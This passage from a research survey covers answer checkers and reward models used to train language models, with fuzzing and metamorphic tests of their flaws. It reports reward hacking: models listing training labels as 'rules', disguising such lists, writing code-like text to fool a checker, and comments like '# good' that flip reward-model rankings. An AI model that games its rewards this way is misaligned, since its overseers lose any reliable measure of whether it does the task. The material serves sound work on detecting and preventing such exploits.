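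Close pairs of drives are more informative but harder to agree on. Ten people who knew Gran Turismo judged pairs of drives for Ma and colleagues and agreed with each other 79% of the time. A test that requires the reward function to match one person's choice on a close pair would raise a false alarm for anyone who chose the other drive.

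## Fuzzing the answer checkers that train language models

A maths problem with a single right answer avoids the disagreements that people had about close pairs of drives. The reward function only has to compare a language model's final answer with a stored one and return 1 or 0. Researchers call such a program a verifier, and training on its decisions reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and credit DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with making the method popular. Other verifiers run a language model's code against unit tests, or check that its requests to other software have the right form.

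Verifiers are cheap to run and need no human judgement on each answer. But a verifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative refuses a right one. Their effects depend on how training uses the reward. In GRPO, the method that DeepSeek-R1 used, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the training code compares each reward with the rest of the group:

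```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

If two answers out of eight earn 1 and the others earn 0, the two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so a false positive teaches the model to repeat a wrong answer, and a false negative usually teaches it to avoid a right one. If the verifier rejects all eight answers, however, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

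### A loose checker beside a strict one

A maths verifier must find the final answer in a long piece of text, tidy it up and compare it with the stored answer. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* shows one training library's verifier, which looks for the word "answer" followed by a colon, takes the last match, removes details such as commas, and treats the answer as invalid if it finds no match. Each of these steps can introduce errors.

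Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, searches for such errors before training starts. Ray starts with simple tasks whose right answers are known. A fuzzer then generates completions, which are texts a model might have written, by making particular kinds of change to each task, such as swapping in a wrong value. Because the fuzzer makes these changes on purpose, Ray can label every completion right or wrong in advance. Two verifiers, one with deliberate bugs and one stricter, then judge each completion. The program records every verdict and calculates all its statistics from those records.

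This pairing is a form of differential testing. Gym's developers hoped their two versions would agree, but Ray wants the verifiers to disagree, because each disagreement points to a possible bug. The following pair imitates Ray's simplest maths bug, which is to accept the first number anywhere in the text:

```
def loose(text, gold):
    numbers = re.findall(r"-?\d+", text)
    return bool(numbers) and int(numbers[0]) == gold

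def strict(text, gold):
    finals = re.findall(r"Final answer: (-?\d+)", text)
    return len(set(finals)) == 1 and int(finals[0]) == gold
```

Suppose the problem is 17 + 25, so the stored answer, `gold`, is 42.

| Completion | Loose | Strict | Which verdict is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 42 and take off 1. Final answer: 41 | accepts | rejects | Strict |
| 17 + 25 = 42. Final answer: 42 | rejects | accepts | Strict |
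| The answer is 42. | accepts | rejects | Loose, unless the task requires the marker |
| Final answer: 42.5 | accepts | accepts | Neither |

Ray calls a completion an exploit candidate when the buggy verifier accepts it and the strict one rejects it. The first and third rows both qualify, but the third answer is correct, so someone has to read the candidates before deciding which verifier to change. Differential testing misses the error in the last row, where both verifiers accept a wrong answer because they stop parsing at the decimal point. A metamorphic relation would catch this error, because a verifier should always reject an accepted whole number once ".5" is added to it.

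Ray's maths bugs also include accepting an answer that lacks the required marker, ignoring two final answers that contradict each other, and tolerating a nearby wrong number. The second family of verifiers checks tool calls, which are requests that a language model writes in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. For example, a user might want a dentist's appointment on 3 May:

```
wanted     {"tool": "schedule_event", "title": "Dentist", "date": "2026-05-03"}
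written    {"tool": "schedule_event", "title": "Dentist", "date": "2026-05-30"}
```

A verifier that only checks whether the required fields are present would reward the second request. Other JSON bugs ignore extra fields, accept a request buried in other text, or miss a field that appears twice with different values. The third family checks code. One of its bugs accepts a program that prints the expected result instead of returning it:

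```
def add(a, b):
    print(5)
```

This function passes a test that adds 2 and 3 if the verifier looks for a 5 in the printed output. The other two code bugs are that the verifier runs only the tests that the model can see and that it fails to stop programs that never finish.

### What the planted bugs let through

Ray repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, each drawing a different sample from a larger fixed pool of completions. The rates are averages over the ten runs.

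| Verifier | Completions per run | Wrong completions | Buggy verifier's false-positive rate | Strict verifier's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 200 | 120 | 0.832 | 0 |
| JSON tool calls | 500 | 500 | 0.869 | 0 |
| Code | 100 | 100 | 0.557 | 0 |

The buggy maths verifier accepted about 100 of the 120 wrong completions in each run. The 95% interval for its acceptance rate is narrow, from 0.824 to 0.841, but it accounts only for random variation in which completions each run drew. It doesn't indicate how often a real model would write such completions. Ray chose both the bugs and the kinds of mistake in the completions, so the high rates are unsurprising.

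The strict verifiers' zeros need similar caution. The JSON and code sets contain no correct completions, so a verifier that rejected everything would do as well on them as Ray's strict versions. Only the maths set, with 80 correct completions per run, could show whether a strict verifier rejects correct completions.

Ray then added the checks one at a time and counted the wrong completions that still got through:

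| Verifier | Wrong completions accepted after each check |
|---|---|
| Maths, of 120 | first number 100 → final-answer marker 28 → contradictions 28 → tight tolerance 0 |
| JSON, of 500 | required fields 437 → tool name 374 → argument values 187 → extra fields 124 → duplicate fields 62 → exact object 0 |
| Code, of 100 | printed text accepted 55 → return values 26 → hidden tests 0 → function name 0 → timeout 0 |

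Ray treats the fixes with the largest drops as the most valuable. These are the final-answer marker for maths and the check on argument values for JSON. This ranking depends on the mix of completions. Ray lists eight kinds of JSON mutation, and every drop in the JSON row is close to either 62.5, an eighth of 500, or three times that. The argument check probably looks best because it stops three of the eight kinds. If the fuzzer had produced mostly duplicate fields, the duplicate check would have looked best.

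The order of the checks also matters. The contradiction check removed nothing, presumably because the marker check had already stopped those completions. The timeout also removed nothing, but it mainly keeps programs that never end from blocking the verifier, which a false-positive rate doesn't measure.

Ray also tested 20 small programs in the style of HumanEval, a set of coding problems. The buggy verifier accepted all 16 wrong programs, and the strict one accepted none. Both accepted all four correct programs.

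### Replaying the cases on published checkers

Ray ran some of the completions through three open-source checkers to see whether real software has similar faults. The math-verify library compares mathematical answers, a checker built on SymPy checks final answers, and jsonschema checks whether JSON data has the fields and types that a specification requires. Coverage is the share of completions that a checker could parse, whether it then accepted or rejected them.

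| Checker | Wrong accepted | Right refused | All accepted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| SymPy checker | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | no right ones in the set | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The jsonschema library parsed none of the 80 completions, so its apparently perfect result in the last row doesn't show that it can judge them correctly. A program that fails on every input would produce the same row. A request with the wrong tool name or date is normally still valid JSON, which suggests that the replay passed the text to jsonschema in a form it couldn't read. Ray therefore treats the result as a format mismatch, not as evidence that schema validation works.

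Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, prints "n/a" instead of 0 when a verifier returns no verdicts, so that a program that crashes doesn't get credit for rejecting wrong answers. The distinction between failing to judge an answer and rejecting it also matters for the SymPy row. The checker accepted all 40 right answers, so the 24 completions it couldn't parse were all wrong. It rejected the other 36 wrong answers on their content.

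The ten false positives from math-verify are also open to dispute. All ten responses give the right value somewhere in the prose, but not in the marked form that Ray's strict verifier requires. Ray describes this as a mismatch between two sets of accepted formats. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains why the library's makers wanted to accept unmarked answers. Hugging Face's public ranking of language models had required each answer to end with a fixed phrase beginning "Final answer is", and it marked right answers wrong when a model phrased the ending differently or put its answer in a box. After Hugging Face switched to math-verify and rescored 3,751 models, scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, and the average score on 1,324 hard problems rose by 4.66 points, although better parsing and comparison of answers also contributed to that rise.

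A checker can reasonably reject "The answer is 42" if the prompt demands a marked answer, but if the purpose is to teach arithmetic, rejecting it penalizes the model for its wording.

Xin found a clear false positive in a reference checker that compares an answer with the stored one first as text, then as numbers, and then with SymPy. The numerical comparison tolerates a relative error of 0.0001, so 10,001 passes as correct when the stored answer is 10,000. Xin tested answers that were off by one and got a verdict on 1,287 of them. The checker rejected all 1,081 whose stored answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose stored answer was 10,000 or more. The overall acceptance rate of 16% doesn't show this threshold, and a fuzzer that generated only small sums would never find it.

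### What an optimizer does with a buggy reward

Ray also tested how easily repeated feedback leads to the bugs, using a fuzzer that kept the completions the buggy verifier accepted and the strict one rejected, then generated variations on them. The share of exploit candidates began at 0.513 for maths, 0.888 for JSON and 0.533 for code, and all three reached 1.000 after one round. Ray gives the number of completions as 100, 200 and 500 respectively, which doesn't match the sizes in the main experiment and may be a slip in the order. The result shows that the exploits survive small changes in wording, but not that they were hard to find, because the fuzzer selected them using the strict verifier's verdicts, which a model in training has no access to.

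Another experiment limited a search to a few verifier queries, with 100 trials for each family. Against the buggy verifiers, the search found an exploit within two queries in 94 maths trials and 98 JSON trials, and within four queries in every trial. It never found one against the strict verifiers. These success rates mostly reflect how many exploits were in the pool. If 86.9% of completions fool the buggy JSON verifier, as in the main experiment, two random picks will include at least one exploit 98% of the time.

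Finally, Ray let two simple optimizers learn from the reward. Template search keeps the completions that score well, changes them and repeats. The policy gradient stores one number for each completion template and adjusts them to pick the rewarded templates more often. This table shows results from the last round of training, with correctness measured as the share of completions that the strict verifier accepts.

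| Optimizer | Task | Buggy reward | Correctness with buggy reward | Correctness with strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template search | Maths | 0.967 | 0.154 | 0.762 |
| Template search | JSON | 1.000 | 0.150 | 0.792 |
| Policy gradient | Maths | 0.972 | 0.169 | 0.906 |
| Policy gradient | JSON | 1.000 | 0.178 | 0.916 |

With the buggy verifiers, the optimizers earned nearly the maximum reward although at most 18% of their completions were correct. The most informative comparison is with the last column, which shows that the pool contained correct templates that the same optimizers could find when the reward favoured them. Ray also reports zero gap between reward and correctness with the strict verifiers, but that is true by construction, since the strict verifier supplied both numbers. Because Ray gives only the last round, the table doesn't show how much of the gap with the buggy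 verifiers the optimizers created and how much was in the pool from the start.

Ray acknowledges that the study didn't train a neural network. A language model can write any text, so it might never produce the planted exploits, or it might find others that no template contains. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) supply part of the missing evidence in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained language models on sums of decimal numbers, using verifiers with planted errors. One verifier accepted any answer within a fixed percentage of the right one, an exaggerated version of the tolerance error Xin found. By about the 50th training step, this verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the models plateaued below the level they reached with a correct verifier.

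Another verifier rewarded any text that contained the word "python". The models learned to write code-like text and made up its output. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier.

Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of accepted wrong answers by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained models did worse, probably because the reward pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low. A false-positive rate measured on a fixed set of completions, as in Ray's main experiment, therefore can't show which of two verifiers will lead to worse models. False positives also don't always become more common during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on faulty code tests for 400 steps, and the share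 of rewarded wrong programs didn't grow.

### Right answers in the wrong format

A strict verifier avoids many of these exploits by accepting fewer formats. Ray warns that too much strictness can increase false negatives, but the SymPy checker accepted all 40 right answers in the replay. Other researchers have measured this effect using a wider range of answers.

Xin tested four verifiers using a metamorphic relation. If a verifier accepts an answer, it should also accept the same answer rewritten without changing its value. Xin applied 43 transformations, some of which did change the meaning, to 4,990 stored answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the harmless rewrites of the kinds they were supposed to handle. With math-verify's default settings, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation. For example, it accepted one half written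 as a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The audit ran on ordinary processors and didn't need a person to judge the answers. It doesn't show how often these failures occur in training, though, because models write some variants more often than others.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on answers written by models. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers were right, after checking that it agreed closely with people. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were right. But the verifiers rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on the hardest set of problems. They also rejected more right answers from stronger models, which can solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

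*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a typical example of a verifier rejecting a right answer. The stored answer to a probability problem was 448/15625, and the rule-based verifier rejected the model's answer of 0.028672, although the two are exactly equal. On 500 maths problems, this verifier rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as the judge rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

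These refusals slow down training. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of the roughly 226,000 answers that a common verifier had rejected were right. Early in one training run, the verifier rejected all eight of the model's answers for half of the problems. When language models rechecked the answers, they found that all eight were wrong for only 35% of the problems. So for about 15% of the problems, the model had given a right answer but learned nothing from it.

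Researchers have not settled whether false positives do more harm than false negatives. Ray considers false positives more dangerous because they lead directly to exploits. Gupta and Joshi cite a code-generation experiment that compared two versions with the same overall amount of random error. The final score was 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives. The difference between the two versions is small next to the drop in either one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* found much larger differences when a model could learn to trigger the error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that its own experiments with verifiers for code don't establish that false positives are intrinsically worse.

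A designer can recover some correct answers without loosening the rules by having a small language model recheck only the answers that the rules reject. When Huang and colleagues did this, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. But the second stage can bring false positives back. Huang and colleagues also tried a model fine-tuned to judge answers. It was more accurate on a fixed test set, but the model in training learned to exploit it. Patterns as simple as empty characters or garbled text could fool verifiers of this kind.

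Gupta and Joshi write in their survey that Xu and colleagues' recheck takes less time, adding about 6% to each training step, and raises accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points. They also note that nobody has reported how often the recheck's small model accepts wrong answers. A designer could estimate this before training by running a fuzzer like Ray's on the recheck alone, with wrong answers that the rules already reject.

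## Checking that a rule survives renaming

Most of the verifier bugs in the last section came from misreading an answer or comparing it too loosely. A verifier that makes neither mistake can still reward the wrong thing if the condition it checks is weaker than the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found language models exploiting this kind of gap. They detected the exploitation with a metamorphic relation, which they then used as the training reward.

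Their tasks come from SLR-Bench, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, labels every train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels. The smallest example in the paper has two trains:

| Train | Its only car | Colour of the car | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | car0 | red | eastbound |
| train1 | car1 | blue | westbound |

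The intended answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. Models write their answers in a logic notation in which `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters stand for any object:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

But a model can also just repeat the labels:

```
eastbound(train0).    westbound(train1).
```

This list of labels ignores the instruction to find the pattern and would be useless for a third train, but an ordinary verifier accepts it. The verifier can't compare an answer with a stored rule word for word, because the same rule can have its conditions in a different order or its variables under different names. Instead, it runs the answer on the examples and checks that the answer is complete, meaning it covers every eastbound train, and consistent, meaning it covers no westbound one. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification.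 The list of labels passes both checks, so it earns full reward.

### The same puzzle with new names

Helff and colleagues' method, isomorphic perturbation testing, runs each answer a second time on a renamed copy of the puzzle. Let B be the facts about the trains and cars, E+ the eastbound examples, E− the westbound ones and H the model's answer. A one-to-one map Φ gives every train and car a new name but leaves attributes such as "red" alone:

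```
complete      B and H together imply eastbound(t) for every t in E+
consistent    B and H together imply eastbound(t) for no t in E−

shortcut      H is complete and consistent on (B, E+, E−)
              but not on (Φ(B), Φ(E+), Φ(E−))
```

In the two-train example, Φ renames train0 and car0 to t1 and c1, and train1 and car1 to t2 and c2. The table shows which trains each answer classifies as eastbound. The third answer, which isn't from the paper, shows why the second run also has to check consistency.

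| Answer | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains with a red car | train0 | t1 | Passes both |
| train0 | train0 | Neither t1 nor t2 | Shortcut, incomplete |
| Every train except train1 | train0 | t1 and t2 | Shortcut, inconsistent |

An answer is itself a small program, which takes facts as input and returns a set of eastbound trains. The test therefore checks a metamorphic relation on that program:

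```
H(Φ(B)) = Φ(H(B))
```

This relation has the same form as the mirror relation for the simulator in the room example, where flipping the input had to flip the output. But the five checks on the room tested reward code that a designer had written, while here the reward code uses the relation to test what the model wrote.

Renaming can't cause a false negative for a rule that contains no object names, because the rule refers only to attributes and to which car belongs to which train, and Φ changes neither. Ray's fuzzer in the last section needed a hand-written strict verifier to expose the loose one, but here the loose verifier serves as the strict one when run on the renamed puzzle.

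The verifier must leave the answer unchanged, because if it also renamed train0 inside the answer, the list would pass again. The new names should not overlap with the old ones. If the verifier only shuffled the names train0 and train1 between the two trains, half of the random shuffles would change nothing. A verifier used for training should also draw new names at random each time, because a model could in principle learn to list a fixed set of replacements next to the originals.

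### Which models listed the trains

There are 50 puzzles at each of 20 difficulty levels, and every model wrote one answer per puzzle. This table shows how many shortcuts Helff and colleagues counted. They consider a puzzle solved only if the answer also passes after renaming.

| Model | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 37 | 331 | 47% |
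| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 81.8% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3 32B and 7B | 0 | 0 | 45% and 11.5% |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 | 0 | 27.5% to 59.8% |

Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. The table's columns add up to 41 shortcuts in the easier half and 459 in the harder half. The paper's text gives 40 and 458, and 84 for GPT-5 Mini at high effort where the table has 83, but these discrepancies don't affect the pattern. GPT-5 Nano produced almost three quarters of the shortcuts. Without it, there are 4 in the easier half and 128 in the harder half, so the concentration on hard puzzles doesn't depend on one model.

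The eight models without RLVR had many chances to cheat. GPT-4o solved only 1% to 2% of the puzzles in the harder half, but it gave wrong rules instead of lists. Failing to find the rule is therefore not enough to make a model take a shortcut. Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR.

The evidence for that conclusion is uneven. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, so the paper lists them as presumed for all OpenAI models. The methods are known for the three open OLMo models, and two of those produced no shortcuts. The third, OLMo-3.1, was trained with RLVR for longer and produced 13 shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles. This fits the idea that more optimization against a weak verifier leads to more shortcuts, but 13 is too few to be strong evidence.

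Some answers disguised the list as a rule. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has car0_1, or another named car, and so on down to car10_1. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may push models to conceal an exploit. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asks for a rule, and this is the easiest way to write a list as one. The answers alone can't show which explanation is right, but renaming exposes both plain and disguised lists.

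These are mostly models from 2025. The same research group has since tested others and publishes the results on its *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*. In July 2026 the leaderboard had more than 50 entries, and over half had no shortcuts, including newer reasoning models such as GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash preview, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's models, counting its open GPT-OSS series, produced about 97% of all the shortcuts, including 140 from o3 Mini alone. This suggests that the shortcut depends on how a developer trains its models, and that RLVR on its own doesn't make it likely.

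The leaderboard also weakens the claim that more reasoning leads to more shortcuts. GPT-5 Mini's count rises with effort, but GPT-5 Nano has 70 shortcuts at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high, and GPT-OSS 120B has 4, 57 and 11. A model that reasons longer has more chances to come up with the list, but it also finds more real rules. GPT-OSS 120B solved 55% of the puzzles at medium effort and 67.5% at high effort.

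### Renaming as the reward

To find out whether the verifier causes the shortcuts, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles, each for about 500 steps. The runs differed only in whether the reward came from the ordinary verifier or the one that renames. During both runs, the researchers recorded the reward each verifier would have given, on a scale up to 10.

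In the first run, the ordinary and renamed rewards rose together until about step 250. The ordinary reward then kept climbing while the renamed reward levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. Because only the verifier differed between the runs, this is much stronger evidence than the comparison between models, but it comes from one small model, one kind of puzzle and one run per verifier.

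The stricter reward adds almost no computation, since the verifier only runs the same short program on a renamed puzzle. The two runs used 64 high-end graphics cards for about 48 hours. According to *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, the group's page for its testing tool, the puzzle collection comes with both verifiers, so anyone who trains on it has to choose between them.

A relation can also adjust the reward without fully determining it. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in demographic wording. A reward model, which is a neural network that scores responses, rates each response under its own prompt and an adapted version under the other prompt. The difference between the two scores then raises or lowers the training reward. If both scores count equally, a response that scores 0.9 under its own prompt and 0.3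 under the other gets a reward of 0.6, which is less than the 0.7 for a response that scores 0.7 under both.

Ordinary quirks of the reward model don't affect this method. For example, if the model scores every response to one prompt slightly higher, the shift disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The paper's hypothesis is that the method favours responses that serve both groups well, but the method doesn't penalise a response that is equally bad under both prompts.

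### A list that survives renaming

An invariance test removes only the shortcuts that break the chosen invariance. Renaming catches answers that depend on names, but a model can list the trains without naming them. Here is an invented puzzle, not one from the paper, with four trains of one car each:

| Train | Colour | Length | Load | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | red | short | coal | east |
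| train1 | red | long | wood | east |
| train2 | blue | short | wood | west |
| train3 | blue | long | coal | west |

The intended rule is again that trains with a red car go east. Another answer copies out the full description of each eastbound train:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red), car_len(C, short), load(C, coal).
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red), car_len(C, long),  load(C, wood).
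```

This answer is complete because it covers train0 and train1, and consistent because neither description fits a blue car. It contains no object names, so it gives the same result under any renaming, and the verifier gives it full reward. But it generalizes no better than the list of names. For example, a fifth train with a short red car full of wood should go east, but neither line covers it.

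A model can write such an attribute list for any puzzle in which no westbound train fits the description of an eastbound one. Nobody knows how often the tested models did so, since any attribute lists would have been counted as solutions. The training experiment can't rule it out either, because a model that had learned to list attributes would earn the same reward from both verifiers, and the gap between the two rewards would stay at zero, as in the second run.

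Two further checks would catch the attribute list, but both can reject good answers. The verifier could limit the length of the rule, since the puzzle asks for a minimal one. The list above has eight conditions where the intended rule has two, and it grows with every eastbound train. But a strict limit also rejects a correct rule with a redundant condition. Alternatively, the verifier could test the answer on new trains, labelled by the rule that generated the puzzle. This is closer to the task's purpose, but several rules may fit the original examples equally well. If train0 in the two-train puzzle had a short car and train1 a long one, "trains with a short car" would be as good an answer as "trains with a red car", but new trains would refute it. This test is fair only if the puzzle has enough examples to exclude every other rule of similar length.

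### Scores that should ignore the wording

For a chat response or a summary there is no rule to run, so developers often train a reward model on people's preferences and use its score as the reward. Its workings are opaque, but a metamorphic test needs only inputs and outputs. In Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, the starting point is RewardBench, a standard test made of prompts with a better and a worse response. The researchers applied 28 changes that should not affect which response is better and required the reward model's choice to stay the same:

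```
RM(x, better) > RM(x, worse)    if and only if    RM(x', better') > RM(x', worse')
```

The test compares rankings instead of raw scores because few changes are perfectly neutral. Putting a response in quotation marks makes it a little uglier, so a lower score might be fair, but putting both responses in quotation marks shouldn't change their order. The table shows the accuracy of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, meaning how often it preferred the better response, and the range of accuracy drops across all ten models. A negative drop means accuracy rose.

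| Change | Accuracy before and after | Drop across ten models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of every text | 91% → 92% | −4 to 2 |
| One word deleted from each text | 91% → 89% | −1 to 4 |
| Better response placed above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 3 to 43 |
| Answer formats of right and wrong maths solutions swapped | 95% → 73% | −1 to 23 |
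| Comment "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | −22 to 20 |
| "# bad" in the right program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 35 to 86 |
| Each program followed by the other, where it never runs | 93% → 15% | 17 to 78 |

Paraphrasing lowered this model's accuracy from 91% to 75%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model systematically ranked the wrong program higher in the last two rows. A language model trained on such a reward could score higher by writing "# good" after each line of its code. Wu and colleagues didn't test that, but a change that flips the ranking is a candidate exploit. The maths result arose because some models had evidently learned to look for a boxed answer. In RewardBench, every right maths solution puts its answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading.

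Some of the failures are probably false alarms. One change converts text to speech and back, which turned "sharks" into "sharps". Another encodes the prompt by shifting each letter two places in the alphabet, but the explanation given to the reward model, as printed in the paper, describes a shift of 13. One model's accuracy fell from 92% to 19% on these prompts. The faulty explanation can't be the whole reason, since the same model's accuracy fell to 28% when the shift really was 13.

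Wu and colleagues then built the relation into the training of a reward model. With s as the human score and y' as a paraphrase of the response y, they minimized

```
(RM(x, y) − s)² + α·(RM(x, y) − RM(x, y'))²
```

with α = 10. The second term penalizes the model for scoring a paraphrase differently. On ordinary chat prompts, the average drop across all the changes shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points, and the model improved on kinds of change that it had never seen in training. It paid for this with accuracy on the original texts, which fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. On safety prompts it was slightly less accurate than the standard model even after the changes. A reward model that gave every response the same score would make the second term zero and be worthless, which is why the first term has to stay.

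Reward models that grade each step of a solution have more chances to make mistakes. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on 4,687 chains of mathematical reasoning by adding redundant steps, reordering independent steps, and inserting phrases such as "clearly". None of these changes should affect whether the answer is right, but for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, padding raised the score by more than 10% in nearly half of the chains.

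The arithmetic explains how padding can pay. Many of these models average the scores of the steps, so adding m steps with an average score of r′ to k steps with an average of r changes the total by

```
m/(k + m) · (r′ − r)
```

Adding four restatements that score 0.9 each to four steps that average 0.6 raises the average to 0.75, though the solution is no better. Restatements tend to score well because repeating something obvious is unlikely to introduce an error. If the model scores them below the average of the other steps, padding lowers the result instead.

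For another model, Math-Shepherd, reordering did the most damage. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the answers started at only 0.381 and fell by 0.152. Part of that drop may come from the test itself, since people who checked a sample of 500 altered chains judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid. Shihab and colleagues removed the chains that failed this check, but nobody checked most of the others.

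The right relation also depends on what a score is supposed to measure. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its concision score and may raise its coverage score, so no single test of length fits both. Their system has an AI agent read the description of each scorer and propose suitable relations. Many of these require the score to move in a particular direction, so a scorer that always returns the same score would fail them. For toxicity, the agent added a sentence to a neutral summary about a neighbourhood programme, comparing a residents' association to a daycare room without using any swear words, and the toxicity score must not fall as a result.

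The agent proposed 133 relations for five scorers. A panel of language model judges accepted 77 after checking the generated examples, and 31 of these exposed at least one fault. A fixed library of human-written relations yielded 21 accepted relations, 10 of which exposed faults, but none in the toxicity or professionalism scorers. No human reviewed the relations or the examples, and a single violation among up to ten examples counted as a fault. Each scorer ran only once per input, so random variation may explain some of the 31.

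## Unit tests as the reward for coding agents

Programs are easier to grade than chat responses because a computer can run them. A language model can therefore learn to code by earning a reward whenever its program passes unit tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and recommends using the results of running the code as the main reward for writing, translating and repairing programs wherever tests exist.

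Coding agents are language models that can open files, edit them and run commands. Their training tasks often come from the history of real software projects, in a format that the benchmark SWE-bench introduced in 2023. Each task pairs a GitHub issue, which reports a bug or a missing feature, with the project's code as it stood before a programmer dealt with the issue. The programmer's own change is the gold patch. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others pass already and should keep passing. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests, and submits a patch:

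```
reward(patch) = 1   if every test passes on the old code plus the patch
                0   otherwise
```

According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), developers widely regard unit tests as the most reliable reward signal for coding tasks. However, the quality of the tests limits the signal's reliability.

### Wrong programs that pass

Any finite suite accepts some wrong programs. A program could store the expected output for every tested input and return nonsense for all others, and adding tests would only make its table longer. Most wrong programs that pass are more ordinary than that. An example comes from Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, who examined the 164 small Python tasks in HumanEval. One task asks for the distinct elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's answer worked roughly like this:

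```
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The last line puts the sorted list back into a set, and a Python set doesn't keep its elements in order.

| Inputs | Right answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

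The first three rows are HumanEval's own inputs. Python's standard version orders a small set of small whole numbers by their remainder after division by 8, so the bug shows only when a number like 8 is in both lists. HumanEval's inputs contain an 8, but never in both lists.

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to find inputs like the one in the last row. For each task, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests and asked it for inputs that would test difficult cases. This produced about 30 seed inputs. A fuzzer then picked seeds at random and changed them according to their type. It added or subtracted 1 from a number, removed, repeated or replaced an item in a list, and cut or repeated part of a string. The fuzzer added valid new inputs to the pool and could change them again. It continued until each task had about 1,000 more inputs.

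The fuzzer also produced invalid inputs, such as a negative length. Any behavior is acceptable on those inputs, so testing with them would cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues wrote conditions such as `n > 0` for 83 of the 164 tasks and discarded inputs that violated them. To check a program's output, they compared it with the reference solution's output on the same input, which is differential testing against a trusted program.

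The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1. Liu and colleagues graded 26 language models on both versions of the benchmark, and almost every pass rate fell. GPT-4's fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama's fell less, from 71.3% to 67.1%, which moved it ahead of ChatGPT. These models are now old, but training on the original tests would have rewarded the same wrong programs that the benchmark counted as right.

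Running 764 tests on every attempt is slow, so Liu and colleagues also looked for a small selection that works almost as well. They compared several ways to choose, and the results for GPT-4 bear on the mutation scores discussed earlier:

| Tests kept | Average per task | GPT-4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
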